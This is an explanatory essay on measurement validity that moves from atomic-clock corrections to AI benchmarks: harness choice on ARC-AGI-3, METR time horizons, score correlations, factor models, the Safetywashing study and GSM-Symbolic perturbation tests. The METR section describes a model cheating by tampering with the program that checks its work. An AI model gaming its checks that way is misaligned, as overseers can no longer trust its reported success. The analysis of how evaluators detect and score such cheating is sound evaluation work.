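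BIPM also corrects the clocks for gravity, by about 1 part in 10¹³ for every 1,000 m of altitude. A clock on a mountain runs faster than one at sea level, but according to general relativity it accurately measures time on the mountain. The correction converts this local time to sea-level time. The arithmetic is the same as for thermal radiation, so closing a gap with a correction doesn't show that the original reading was wrong.

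A full model of a clock includes several such effects. In *Accuracy evaluation of NIST-F1*, Jefferts, Shirley and colleagues correct an American caesium clock for the effects of magnetic fields, thermal radiation, gravity and collisions between atoms, and evaluate many others that turn out to be very small.

*Measurement of the Blackbody Radiation Shift of the 133Cs Hyperfine Transition* explains that experimenters can measure the radiation shift in two ways. In the indirect method, they apply a constant electric field to the atoms, measure the change in frequency and calculate the shift that thermal radiation would cause. In the direct method, they run a clock at different temperatures. For a time the two methods gave different answers. *High-accuracy calculation of black-body radiation shift in 133Cs primary frequency standard* reports that a recent direct measurement differed from the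 most accurate indirect one by about two standard deviations. Its calculation from atomic theory supported the indirect value.

The dispute gave physicists a reason to build clocks that hardly need the correction. At 80 K the shift is about 1/200 of its size at 300 K, so a cold clock can be used to check the corrections applied to warm ones. *High-accuracy measurement of the blackbody radiation frequency shift* (2014) describes another direct measurement, made with three primary clocks at different temperatures. When scientists linked caesium clocks in Germany and France by 1,400 km of optical fibre, the clocks agreed to within 3 parts in 10¹⁶, less than a fiftieth of the radiation shift at room temperature.

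### When to trust a correction

Making two results agree by subtracting the difference between them doesn't show that either is right. If a physicist found the two clocks 5 parts in 10¹⁵ apart and subtracted that amount from the warmer one, they would agree, but she would have no more reason to think the cooler clock was right, and she wouldn't know how to correct a third clock at 30 °C.

The theory of thermal radiation predicts a shift of about 1.8 parts in 10¹⁴ for the third clock, and an experiment could show that the prediction is wrong. A correction deserves trust when its size can be estimated without using the disagreement it is meant to explain, and when it also predicts results not yet observed. A correction that meets neither condition only makes the results agree, as does widening an uncertainty after seeing that two results conflict.

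Jalloh proposes a further check for physical quantities. Two procedures can't measure the same quantity if their models give results with different dimensions. A column of mercury gives pressure as height times density times gravitational acceleration, which has the dimensions of force divided by area, as pressure should. The check is useful because it doesn't depend on the details of either instrument, but passing it doesn't prove that the quantities are the same, since torque and energy have the same dimensions. It doesn't help with benchmark scores because all percentages are dimensionless, so a reasoning score and a politeness score would pass. Jalloh accepts that fields without a system of dimensions need other evidence.

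Even a well-supported correction may fail outside the range where people have tested it. Mercury freezes at about −39 °C, so nobody can use a mercury thermometer to check a new instrument at −100 °C. The new instrument may agree with the mercury thermometer wherever both work and still have an error that appears only at lower temperatures.

### Whether there is one quantity to find

In 1927 the physicist Percy Bridgman argued that a concept means nothing more than the operations used to measure it, a view called operationalism. This avoids the problem by treating different methods as measuring different quantities. Length measured with rulers and length measured by timing electromagnetic pulses are strictly "length-1" and "length-2". Bridgman allowed people to use one name for both while the results agree within experimental error, but warned them to check the agreement again whenever they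 extend the concept to new cases. This is good advice for benchmarks, because two harnesses might give the same scores for weak models and very different scores for strong ones.

As a general theory, though, operationalism makes it impossible for an instrument to be wrong. The 40-degree clock would measure 40-degree seconds perfectly, and nobody would have had reason to correct it. The theory also fits badly with Bridgman's own research. His work on extremely high pressures, which won him a Nobel Prize in 1946, required him to calibrate his gauges and remove errors from them, which makes little sense if each gauge defines its own kind of pressure. Bridgman later modified his view, holding that operations are necessary but not sufficient for meaning.

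Realists hold that quantities have values whether or not anyone measures them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they argue that this explains why different procedures often give similar results, since the procedures are sensitive to the same facts. Isaac's main example is Avogadro's constant, the number of particles in a mole of a substance. Jean Perrin estimated it from the jittering of small particles in a fluid. Robert Millikan measured the charge of one electron with oil drops, and dividing the charge of a mole of electrons by his result also gives the constant. The jitter that Perrin used as evidence was only noise in Millikan's experiment, so a mistake about it would have affected their results in different ways.

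Isaac accepts that measurement depends on models, and claims only that agreement between different methods is evidence of something stable in the world, even if the theory about it is wrong. This seems right, and it makes Tal's argument less worrying in practice. A hidden error is still possible, but unlikely when methods with different weaknesses reach the same value. Agreement provides much less evidence when the methods share a weakness, as Regnault's air thermometers may have.

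In *Measurement Accuracy Realism*, Teller objects that even if exact quantities exist, our terms for quantities don't pick one out. For example, "the speed of sound in the Sydney Opera House" doesn't specify whether the doors are open or an audience is present, and the temperature varies across the hall. The definition of the second has a similar problem, because it refers to an atom at 0 K, a temperature no real atom can reach.

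His objection means that, beyond a certain level of detail, there is no answer to whether these procedures measure exactly the same quantity, although we can still tell a 20-degree clock from a 40-degree one. The uncertainties in the test of agreement therefore have to include definitional uncertainty. If that is very large, as it often is for AI benchmarks, the definition needs work before anyone looks for errors.

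### Two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 consists of interactive environments, like simple video games, whose rules the player has to work out. People can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation explains in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the score of 62.7% comes from its Standard harness, which doesn't depend on the model's provider. The score of 99.9% comes from its Provider Adapter harness, which uses features OpenAI designed for managing context, the text available to a model as it works.

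Choosing a harness mainly means choosing which quantity to measure. The Standard score measures how well the model plays with the same support that other models get, and ARC Prize treats it as the like-for-like figure. The Provider Adapter score measures how well the model plays when it uses its developer's tools. A researcher comparing models from several companies would normally want the first, while a customer who will use Astra with OpenAI's tools would learn more from the second. Astra's 99.9% is a Provider Adapter score, so comparing it with another model's Standard score would compare two different quantities.

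How much of the gap counts as error depends on which quantity we want to measure. If it is performance with common support, the 62.7% needs no correction for the missing tools. It could still be inaccurate for other reasons, such as a bug that made the Standard harness delete text it was supposed to keep. If the quantity is the best performance Astra can achieve with any general-purpose tools, 62.7% is at least 37 points too low, and the limited support causes a systematic error. The 99.9% could also be inaccurate, for instance if the adapter gave the model hints about the games.

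An evaluator might suspect that context management explains the whole gap. She could add OpenAI's features to the Standard harness one at a time, or remove them from the other harness, and measure how the score changes. If forgetting is the problem, Astra should also fail more often in long games than in short ones. These experiments would support a correction for Astra, but they wouldn't justify adding 37 points to other models' Standard scores, because those models may forget less or may be unable to use the tools.

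### Three time horizons for one model

METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures their time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In a June 2026 post on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR gave horizons of 11.3 hours, about 71 hours and more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored cheating.

An invented example shows how a scoring rule can make so much difference. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks that each take a skilled person 20 hours. Without cheating, it solves 30 and fails 30. It cheats on the other 40, for example by tampering with the program that checks its work.

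| Cheating counts as | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | 30 of 100 | 30% |
| Neither (those runs are dropped) | 30 of 60 | 50% |
| Success | 70 of 100 | 70% |

The model's time horizon is therefore below 20 hours by the first rule, exactly 20 hours by the second and above 20 hours by the third, even though nobody disputes what happened in any of the 100 runs.

Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model does the work as intended, which is what someone who wants to delegate a task needs to know. Counting it as success measures how often the model gets a passing result by any means. Each rule suits the quantity it measures, so the choice between them depends on which quantity you want to know.

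Many readers will instead want to know how often the model could do the work if it had no way to cheat. Suppose the evaluator closes the loopholes and repeats the 40 runs in which the model cheated, and the model solves 10 of them. Its overall success rate is then 40%, so as estimates of this quantity, the three rules' results are either too low (30%) or too high (50% and 70%). Dropping the runs gives the right answer only if the model would have solved the tasks it cheated on as often as the others. This is doubtful, since a model may be more likely to cheat when it is stuck.

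METR's figures can also contain ordinary errors. If reviewers mistake an honest solution for cheating, the lowest figure becomes too low, and if they miss some cheating, it becomes too high. The two larger figures, 71 and 270 hours, have a more serious problem. METR stated in May 2026, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Both figures are far above that limit, so they could be badly wrong even for readers who have chosen the matching scoring rule, and METR itself doesn't regard its June figures as robust. The 11.3-hour figure is below the limit, so it is the most useful of the three for readers who want to know about work done as intended.

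### A decision procedure

Someone faced with two conflicting results can work through these steps:

1. Write down the quantity that each result is supposed to be a value of, including conditions such as the harness, the tools allowed and the treatment of cheating. If the quantities differ, give them different names and report both results.
2. If the quantity is the same, compare the difference between the results with their combined uncertainty, including any vagueness in the definition. A difference within that uncertainty needs no further explanation, but very wide uncertainties mean that the agreement is weak evidence.
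3. If the difference is larger, look for errors in each procedure, and correct only those whose size can be estimated without using the disagreement.
4. Test the corrections on new systems or under new conditions. If the results still agree, treat the procedures as measuring one quantity within the range tested.
5. If they don't agree, find out what the gap depends on. If it depends on a condition that the definition leaves open, choose a value for that condition and return to step 1. If nobody can explain the gap, report both results and don't average them.

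## Testing whether measures track the same property by comparing scores

An evaluator who has two tests meant to measure the same property can run both on many models and see how closely the scores agree. If two reasoning tests correlate only 0.56, they may measure different abilities, or they may measure the same ability with so much noise that a much higher correlation is impossible. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman published a correction that helps distinguish the two cases.

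### Correcting for noise

Independent noise in two tests increases the variance of each but adds nothing to their covariance, so it lowers the correlation. Spearman's correction reverses this:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2).

If two tests have reliabilities of 0.80 and 0.70, the square root of their product is 0.748, which is the highest correlation the tests could show if they measured exactly the same thing. Dividing an observed correlation by 0.748 corrects it for noise. An observed correlation of 0.56 becomes 0.75, so noise explains only part of the disagreement, and noise-free versions of the tests would still rank many models differently. An observed correlation of 0.72 becomes 0.96, so noise explains nearly all of the disagreement. Even a corrected correlation of 1 would only show that the scores rise together in these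 models, because scores on a recall test can rise with reasoning ability without depending on it.

The correction assumes that the errors in the two tests are unrelated to each other and to the true values. It also requires reliabilities to be estimated on the same population of models and to cover every kind of random error. For example, rerunning the same questions doesn't show how much a score depends on the choice of questions, so a reliability based only on reruns may be too high and the correction too small.

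The evaluator also needs enough models. With 50 independent models, an observed correlation of 0.56 has a 95% interval of about 0.33 to 0.73, which becomes 0.45 to 0.97 after correction for unreliability, so the tests could measure almost the same thing. With 500 models, the corrected interval is 0.66 to 0.83, which rules this out if the reliabilities are right.

Shared errors make the corrected correlation too high. For example, an evaluator might run both tests in one session on a server that randomly cuts off some models' answers. A model that loses answers on one test will then often lose them on the other. If the noise-free scores correlate 0.6 and the errors correlate 0.5, the observed correlation rises from 0.45 to 0.57, and the correction gives 0.76 instead of 0.6.

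Spearman's correction can't remove a stable influence that affects both tests. For example, if some models are better than others at multiple-choice questions, this skill affects their scores in every run, so it raises the reliability of both tests as well as the correlation between them.

### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a way to detect such influences. They asked for convergent evidence, that measures of the same property agree, and discriminant evidence, that measures of different properties agree less. For instance, a depression questionnaire should agree better with an interview about depression than with a questionnaire about anxiety. To check this, researchers measure each property by each method and put the correlations in a table, which Campbell and Fiske called a multitrait-multimethod matrix.

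Here is an invented matrix for reasoning and honesty. Each property has a multiple-choice test and a test with free-form answers that an AI judge scores. The figures in brackets are reliabilities.

| | Reasoning, multiple-choice | Honesty, multiple-choice | Reasoning, judged | Honesty, judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, multiple-choice | (0.80) | | | |
| Honesty, multiple-choice | 0.32 | (0.80) | | |
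| Reasoning, judged | 0.64 | 0.16 | (0.80) | |
| Honesty, judged | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.32 | (0.80) |

These tests do well. The two reasoning tests correlate at 0.64 despite their different formats, as do the two honesty tests. Reasoning and honesty tests correlate at only 0.16 when their formats differ and at 0.32 when they share a format, so the shared format adds 0.16.

The numbers follow from assuming that the property accounts for 64% of the variance in each test, the format for 16% and noise for 20%, and that reasoning and honesty themselves correlate 0.25. If the property accounts for only 20% and the format for 60%, the reliabilities stay the same but the correlations change:

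| Pair of tests | Property dominates | Format dominates |
|---|---|---|
| Same property, different format | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| Different property, same format | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Different property, different format | 0.16 | 0.05 |

An evaluator with only the two multiple-choice tests in the second case would see a correlation of 0.65, or 0.81 after correcting for noise, and might conclude that reasoning and honesty are nearly the same property. A second multiple-choice test of honesty would also mislead her. It would correlate 0.80 with the first honesty test, or 1 after correction, which looks like perfect convergent evidence even though honesty accounts for a fifth of the variance.

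The matrix reveals the problem only if the formats really differ. Two prompts for the same AI judge are a poor choice of formats, because the judge may give long answers higher scores under both.

### Applying the matrix to AI benchmarks

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, adapted this method to AI. They ran 53 models from 31 families on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by the property each is meant to measure, such as reasoning, bias or refusal of harmful requests. They dropped four benchmarks that barely separated the models and four with problems in how models formatted their answers, then compared how the remaining 48 rank the models. Because these benchmarks were not designed as a set, the matrix lacks some combinations of property and format.

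The capability benchmarks gave convergent evidence but little discriminant evidence. Rankings on reasoning benchmarks often matched rankings on knowledge benchmarks as closely as they matched one another. Answers to individual questions showed the same pattern. Desai and colleagues predicted these answers with a statistical model similar to the Rasch model. They first gave each AI model one ability for a pair of benchmarks, then a separate ability for each benchmark. They scored the predictions by how often the predicted probability of being correct was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one. Separate abilities raised this figure by 1.1 percentage points for pairs of one reasoning and one knowledge benchmark, and by 1.6 points for pairs of reasoning benchmarks. By this test, two reasoning benchmarks differ slightly more from each other than from a knowledge benchmark.

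Scores on safety benchmarks with the same label often correlated weakly, and some pairs for bias, refusal or the detection of unsafe content correlated negatively. The benchmarks may still be accurate, because a label like "bias" may cover several properties that don't correlate. For example, a model could avoid stereotypes when it answers questions and still treat loan applicants unfairly.

Format mattered at least as much as the property. Among benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared property did. When the comparison was only between AI-judged benchmarks and all others, a shared property no longer predicted higher agreement. For example, a refusal benchmark with multiple-choice answers ranked models more like other multiple-choice benchmarks than like the refusal benchmarks that use a judge. Similarly,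 the gender and race parts of one bias benchmark agreed better with each other than its gender part did with the gender part of another.

Comparing scores can also call a single benchmark's label into question. BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, includes questions such as who is strong, given that Maria and John often go to the gym together. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. The average absolute correlation of BBQ's share of correct answers with reasoning benchmarks was 0.15 higher than with other bias benchmarks (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). This suggests that the share of correct answers partly measures reasoning, though bias benchmarks agree only weakly with one another, which makes them a poor standard for comparison.

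Two measures of the same property can also correlate negatively. Models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones, so they score higher on refusal benchmarks and lower on over-refusal benchmarks. Desai and colleagues treat this as a successful distinction between two concepts, but a single property, general caution, could raise the first score and lower the second. To show that the two kinds of refusal can vary separately, someone would need to find models that refuse only harmful requests, or only harmless ones.

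### Abilities that rise together with size

Larger models tend to do better at most tasks, which may explain why capability benchmarks are so hard to tell apart. If two otherwise unrelated abilities each correlate 0.7 with model size, they will correlate 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49, with each other. To see what remains when size is held fixed, an evaluator can calculate a partial correlation,

(*r*₁₂ − *r*₁ₛ*r*₂ₛ) / √((1 − *r*₁ₛ²)(1 − *r*₂ₛ²)),

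where *r*₁₂ is the correlation between the two scores, and *r*₁ₛ and *r*₂ₛ are their correlations with size. If the two scores correlate 0.60 and each correlates 0.7 with size, the partial correlation is 0.11 / 0.51, or only 0.22.

In the leaderboard results that Kearns analysed, the average correlation between 19 sets of tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after he removed the part of each score that model size predicted. Size therefore accounts for some of the agreement, but most of it remains. Some of the rest may reflect the amount and quality of training data, which can differ greatly between models of the same size.

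### Factor models

With 19 sets of tasks there are 171 correlations to explain. A factor model explains them with a few unobserved properties, called factors. With two factors, a model's score on benchmark *i* is

score*ᵢ* = *l*ᵢ₁*f*₁ + *l*ᵢ₂*f*₂ + *e*ᵢ.

Here *f*₁ and *f*₂ are the model's levels of the two factors, and *e*ᵢ is error specific to the benchmark. The weights *l*ᵢ₁ and *l*ᵢ₂, called loadings, show how strongly the score responds to each factor.

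With a single factor and standardised scores, the correlation between two benchmarks equals the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.9 for algebra, 0.8 for geometry and 0.7 for history predict correlations of 0.72 between algebra and geometry, 0.63 between algebra and history, and 0.56 between geometry and history. If the observed correlation between algebra and geometry is 0.85, one factor isn't enough to explain the scores. A second factor affecting only those two, which a researcher might call mathematical ability, could account for the difference.

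Researchers disagree about how many factors are needed to explain AI benchmark scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found one factor that accounted for 75% of the variance in the scores of 156 models on 10 benchmarks. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) divides broad abilities such as language understanding into several finer skills, and *One Capability or Many?* (2026) cites a study that found eight factors in the scores of 60 models on 44 benchmarks. The number depends partly on the models, the benchmarks and the rule for when to stop adding factors. For instance, ten broad benchmarks could hardly reveal eight separate abilities.

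#### Adding model size to a factor model

Ordinary factor models ignore the size of the models being tested, so their factors can be proxies for size. Scaling laws predict performance from size or from the amount of computation used in training, but they don't account for measurement error. One recent kind first estimates abilities by principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores along which models differ most. This analysis has no separate term for error, so the effect of an odd answer format on one benchmark can end up in the estimate of ability.

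Kearns combines the two approaches in what he calls the structured capabilities model, in which size influences abilities and abilities influence scores. Size is measured as the logarithm of the number of parameters. Each ability also has a part that size doesn't explain, and each benchmark has its own error. He also transformed the scores to allow for guessing and for the ceiling at 100%, so that a rise from 90% to 95% counts for more than a rise from 50% to 55%.

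He fitted the structured model to results for 4,395 openly available language models on 19 parts of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of tasks such as detecting sarcasm and tracking objects as people swap them. In an ordinary factor model, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the tasks shared. In the structured model, three large factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. The first was strongest on simple counting and parsing, the second on tasks that needed common sense, and the third on tasks with many steps.

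Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was a stand-in for size. But he also reports a version that transforms the scores and leaves out size, and it found almost the same three factors, with 41%, 37% and 14%. The transformation alone could therefore have removed the dominant factor. Including size improved two statistics that weigh a model's fit against its complexity, but made the other measures of fit slightly worse. All three large factors still rose with size.

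The evidence that the structured model predicts better is also weak. Kearns left out each of the 19 sets of tasks in turn, estimated abilities from the other 18, and used the lower 80% of scores on the missing set to predict the top 20%. The structured model had an average squared error of 1.16, compared with 1.47 for the method based on principal components, and it did better on 12 of the 19 sets. The difference wasn't statistically significant (*p* = 0.64), and about 70% of it came from a single set, on the order of events. The structured model is still a sensible way to include size.

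### The Safetywashing study

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested whether safety benchmarks measure anything beyond general capability, which matters to anyone who cites them as evidence of progress in safety. The title refers to presenting gains in capability as gains in safety. The models tested are now far behind the leading ones.

Ren and colleagues collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, including GSM8K, and standardised them. They used each model's score on the first principal component, which captured about 71% of the variance, as its capability score. They then calculated the rank correlation between this score and the models' scores on each safety benchmark. Rank correlation compares only the order of the models. They reversed safety scores where necessary so that higher always meant safer.

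| Benchmark | A higher score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Better recognition of moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Fewer common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Better conversation | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Less discrimination in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human jailbreaks | Fewer successful attempts to get around safeguards | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Less repetition of the user's opinion | −0.67 |
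| WMDP, biology | Less knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. The 12 capability benchmarks had correlations of 0.62 to 0.90 with the capability score, so this correlation alone does not distinguish TruthfulQA from a capability benchmark. Ren and colleagues compare this to the jangle fallacy, the mistake of assuming that two measures capture different properties because they have different names.

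WMDP shows why the size of a correlation matters as well as its sign. Ren and colleagues class it as unlikely to be used for safetywashing because more capable models score worse on it. But its correlation with capability was −0.88, so in these models the WMDP score was almost a capability score with the sign reversed.

#### A calibration score that follows capability

For one measure the study explains exactly how capability gets in. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Researchers often measure calibration with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened, where lower is better. For a model's confidence in its chosen answers, this score has two parts:

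Brier score = calibration error + average of *p*(1 − *p*),

where *p* is the share of answers that are right at a given level of confidence. If one model always states 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time, its calibration error is 0 and its Brier score is 0.09. Another that always states 60% and is right 60% of the time is equally well calibrated, but its Brier score is 0.24. Comparing the two models by Brier score therefore rewards the first for knowing more answers. In the language models that Ren and colleagues tested, Brier scores had a correlation of 0.96 with the share correct, while a score based only on the calibration error had a correlation of 0.20.

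#### Objections and replies

In a discussion of the study under the post *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, one reader objected that the correlations describe past model releases more than they describe the benchmarks. Newer models may be both more capable and safer because developers have added more safety training over time. If developers began to remove dangerous knowledge from their most capable models, WMDP's correlation would rise even though the test hadn't changed. Someone could also lower a benchmark's correlation by choosing models with unusual amounts of safety training.

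An author agreed that the correlations don't show causation and may not hold for future models, but defended them as a practical starting point for finding safety problems that will persist as models improve. He suggested calculating them within one class or family of models. That would remove some differences in training, but models in a family often differ mainly in size, so unrelated abilities would be even more likely to rise together.

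These objections limit what the study can show, but its main warning still holds. If a score rises whenever capability does, a higher score isn't enough to show that a developer has done anything extra for safety. The benchmark may still measure safety, since knowing more may make a model's answers more truthful. A low correlation with capability doesn't show that a benchmark is good, because random scores would also have a correlation close to 0.

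#### How many independent models there are

The 26 chat models came from only eight developers, and eight of the models were versions of Alibaba's Qwen1.5. Models that share training data and methods tend to share strengths and faults, so they don't count as independent cases. In the extreme case, the five models in each of 10 families get identical scores, and the 50 models provide no more information than 10 would. The 95% interval around an observed correlation of 0.56 would then run from −0.11 to 0.88, instead of from 0.33 to 0.73. Desai and colleagues allowed for this by resampling whole families when calculating intervals for their correlations. Kearns's 4,395 models also amount to far fewer than 4,395 independent cases. An earlier study reduced 3,862 models from a previous version of the same leaderboard to 591, partly by removing near-duplicates.

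### Later evidence on safety and capability

Later studies confirm that how closely safety scores track capability scores depends on the benchmark. Desai and colleagues found that scores on benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour tracked capability scores more closely than they tracked scores on other benchmarks with the same label. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models choose harmful actions, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a popular rating of general ability.

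*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) compared safety benchmarks for AI agents, including R-Judge, in which models judge whether an agent's behaviour is unsafe, and AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful requests. Across 18 models, the correlation between the two was 0.02. It had been −0.64 across seven models, which looked like a trade-off between recognising unsafe behaviour and refusing harmful requests. But with only seven models, the 95% interval ran from roughly −0.94 to 0.22, so even that result gave little support for a trade-off.

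AgentHarm scores correlated much more strongly with scores on prompts from StrongREJECT, a test of resistance to jailbreaks. The correlation was 0.72 across 19 models, after adjusting for general knowledge. Both tests score compliance with harmful requests, so this is convergent evidence that they measure such compliance. It doesn't show that either test measures safety in general.

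## Testing what a score responds to by changing the tasks

If the models that reason best also remember the most, comparing their scores can't show whether a test measures reasoning or recall. An evaluator can find out by changing the tasks, for example by using new problems, where remembering the old ones doesn't help.

These experiments test two predictions. Scores should stay the same when the evaluator changes a task feature that is irrelevant to the construct, and the scores or answers should change accordingly when she changes one that matters to it.

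A test of theory of mind is meant to measure the ability to work out what other people believe and want. In a typical story, Anna puts her keys in a drawer and leaves the room, and Ben moves them to a box. A model asked where Anna will look first should answer "the drawer". Renaming the characters shouldn't change that answer, but if Anna watches Ben through a glass door, the right answer becomes "the box". A model that always names the first hiding place in the story will still be right when the characters are renamed, but it will be wrong when Anna sees the keys being moved.

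In 2023 the psychologist Tomer Ullman made changes like this to stories that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had answered questions about correctly. In one story, a bag labelled "chocolate" contains popcorn, and the question is what someone who reads the label will believe is inside. Ullman made the bag transparent, so the person could see the popcorn, but the model still answered "chocolate". That result is too old to show anything about current models. A right answer from a current model wouldn't show much either, because Ullman's versions have been public for years and may be in its training data.

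These experiments suit the causal definition of validity from Borsboom and colleagues because they show which features of a task cause the answers to change. They don't fully test whether a measure meets that definition, since the evaluator changes the tasks and not the model's ability.

### Designing the experiment

An evaluator can proceed in five steps:

1. Use the definition of the construct to list features that shouldn't matter. For arithmetic reasoning, these might include names, wording and the format of the answer.
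2. Write matched items that differ from the originals in only one of these features.
3. Run every version several times on each model.
4. Compare the change in scores with the variation between runs of the original items.
5. Add a baseline that withholds the information a model needs to answer.

Whether a change to a task is irrelevant depends on how the construct is defined. Using larger numbers, for example, is irrelevant only if the construct excludes calculation. People who write exams seldom ask the same question in several phrasings, but Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark makers do so, because small changes in wording can affect how language models respond.

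The fourth step matters because some answers change even when the question doesn't. Suppose a model solves 180 of 200 original problems, and 168 when the names in them are changed. It solves 20 problems only in the original version and 8 only in the new one, so 28 results change. If rerunning the originals also changes about 10 results in each direction, most of the 28 changes are probably noise. The score drops by 6 points, with a 95% interval of about 1 to 11. The evaluator has some evidence that names matter, but she needs more problems or more runs to estimate the effect more precisely.

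For the fifth step, she could delete the story about the keys and leave only the question and two possible answers. Guessing would then get 50% right. If a model gets 80%, it must be using clues in the wording of the options or its memory of the test. In a word problem, she could delete one of the numbers. A model that still gives the original answer has probably memorised it, unless the remaining text allows a good guess.

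### Altered arithmetic problems

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) applied this method to GSM8K. They turned 100 of its problems into templates in which names and numbers could vary, and generated 50 versions of each. Most of the 25 models they tested did worse on the new versions than on the originals. Changing only the names had little effect on average scores, while changing the numbers lowered them more. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were imitating steps from their training data rather than reasoning logically.

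They also pointed to the variation in scores among the 50 sets of new problems. The best and worst scores of Google's Gemma2-9B were more than 12 points apart, and those of Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini about 15 points apart. But a model that makes occasional mistakes could produce gaps that large even if it did equally well on the original problems and the new ones. If it has an 80% chance of solving each problem, its scores on sets of 100 will have a standard deviation of 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 sets will typically be about 18 points apart.

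The drop in scores from the original problems to the new versions is better evidence, but weaker than it first appeared. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 of the models with a statistical method that treats the 50 versions of a problem as related, and found a significant change in only 8. The new problems also contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to keep the ranges similar. When the analysis accounted for this difference, the change was no longer significant for 4 of the 8 models.

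Długosz and colleagues then had these 8 models write a short program for each problem and let a computer do the arithmetic. The size of the numbers no longer had a significant effect. For Microsoft's Phi-2, the drop on altered problems disappeared too, which suggests that the model could set up the calculations but struggled to carry them out. They found a better explanation than patterns learned in training for all but two of the 8 models. Their results don't rule out a drop in the other 12 models, because a drop of a few points is hard to detect with 100 original problems.

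The retest covered only older models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) reports that, on the same 100 problems, stronger models largely handled new phrasings and formats. The weakness that these alterations exposed in 2024 thus seems much smaller in better models, at least on grade-school arithmetic.

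### When an alteration makes the task harder

A drop in scores does not necessarily show that a model lacks the ability, because the altered task may be harder. Mirzadeh and colleagues deliberately made some problems harder. In one original problem, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so a 60-minute call costs $31. In a longer version, the price falls again to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, so the call costs $24. A third version adds a 25% discount on bills over $10, so the call costs $18.

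Scores fell as the problems got longer, as they should on a valid test of multi-step reasoning. Mirzadeh and colleagues argue that the scores fell faster than the number of steps rose, which they see as a sign of imitation. That argument depends on an accurate count of the steps, and they acknowledge that an extra clause doesn't always add exactly one step.

Their most striking experiment added irrelevant statements to the problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Statements like this lowered the score of Microsoft's Phi-3-mini by more than 65 points. Even OpenAI's o1-preview, then one of the strongest models, scored considerably lower when they were added.

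This result could mean that the models misunderstood the question. Nearly every number in a school problem matters, so a pupil might also assume that the small kiwis don't count. Mirzadeh and colleagues partly addressed the worry about difficulty by showing the models eight solved versions of the same problem that left out the irrelevant statement. Some models improved greatly, but others still did about as badly, even though the examples showed the right steps.

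The best way to separate added difficulty from a missing ability is to give people the same altered items. If people drop from 90% to 84% and a model drops from 90% to 70%, added difficulty accounts for 6 points of the model's drop, and the other 14 need a different explanation. Mirzadeh and colleagues say that a pupil who understood the maths wouldn't be affected by a change of names, which is plausible, but they tested only models.

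Researchers have made this comparison with letter-string puzzles, such as "if abc becomes abd, what does ijk become?" *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) describes the results. One study found that GPT-3, released in 2020, solved such puzzles about as well as people. Later studies varied the puzzles in ways that didn't affect people's performance, but GPT-3 and GPT-4 both did worse. Because people did as well as before, the new puzzles probably didn't require much more reasoning.

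Human controls also have a weakness, because people and models find different things hard. A row of punctuation marks in place of digits might hardly bother a person but be difficult for a language model, which reads text in chunks that may divide the row awkwardly. Bean and colleagues therefore recommend testing such side skills separately. An evaluator who suspects that a strict answer format is causing failures can ask the model to copy out a known answer in that format. If the model fails at this too, the drop in its score is weak evidence about its reasoning.

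*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* found that irrelevant statements still caused mistakes, but only GPT-4o mini's performance collapsed. For the stronger models in that study, the effect was less dramatic than the one reported in 2024.

### Exposure to test items

Answers that a model remembers from training are an irrelevant cause of higher scores, and their effect is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose a model can work out a share *p* of the problems and remembers the answers to a share *m*, whether or not it could have worked them out. Its score is

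*p* + (1 − *p*)*m*.

If *p* is 75% and *m* is 20%, the model scores 80%. On new problems of the same difficulty it scores 75%, so the 5-point gap comes from memory. If *p* is 95%, the same amount of memory adds only 1 point. A small gap therefore doesn't show that a strong model was never trained on the test.

Changing the numbers in a problem makes a remembered answer useless, but a model can still follow remembered steps. Neither helps with a wholly new problem, but it is hard to make sure that the new problems are no harder than the old ones.

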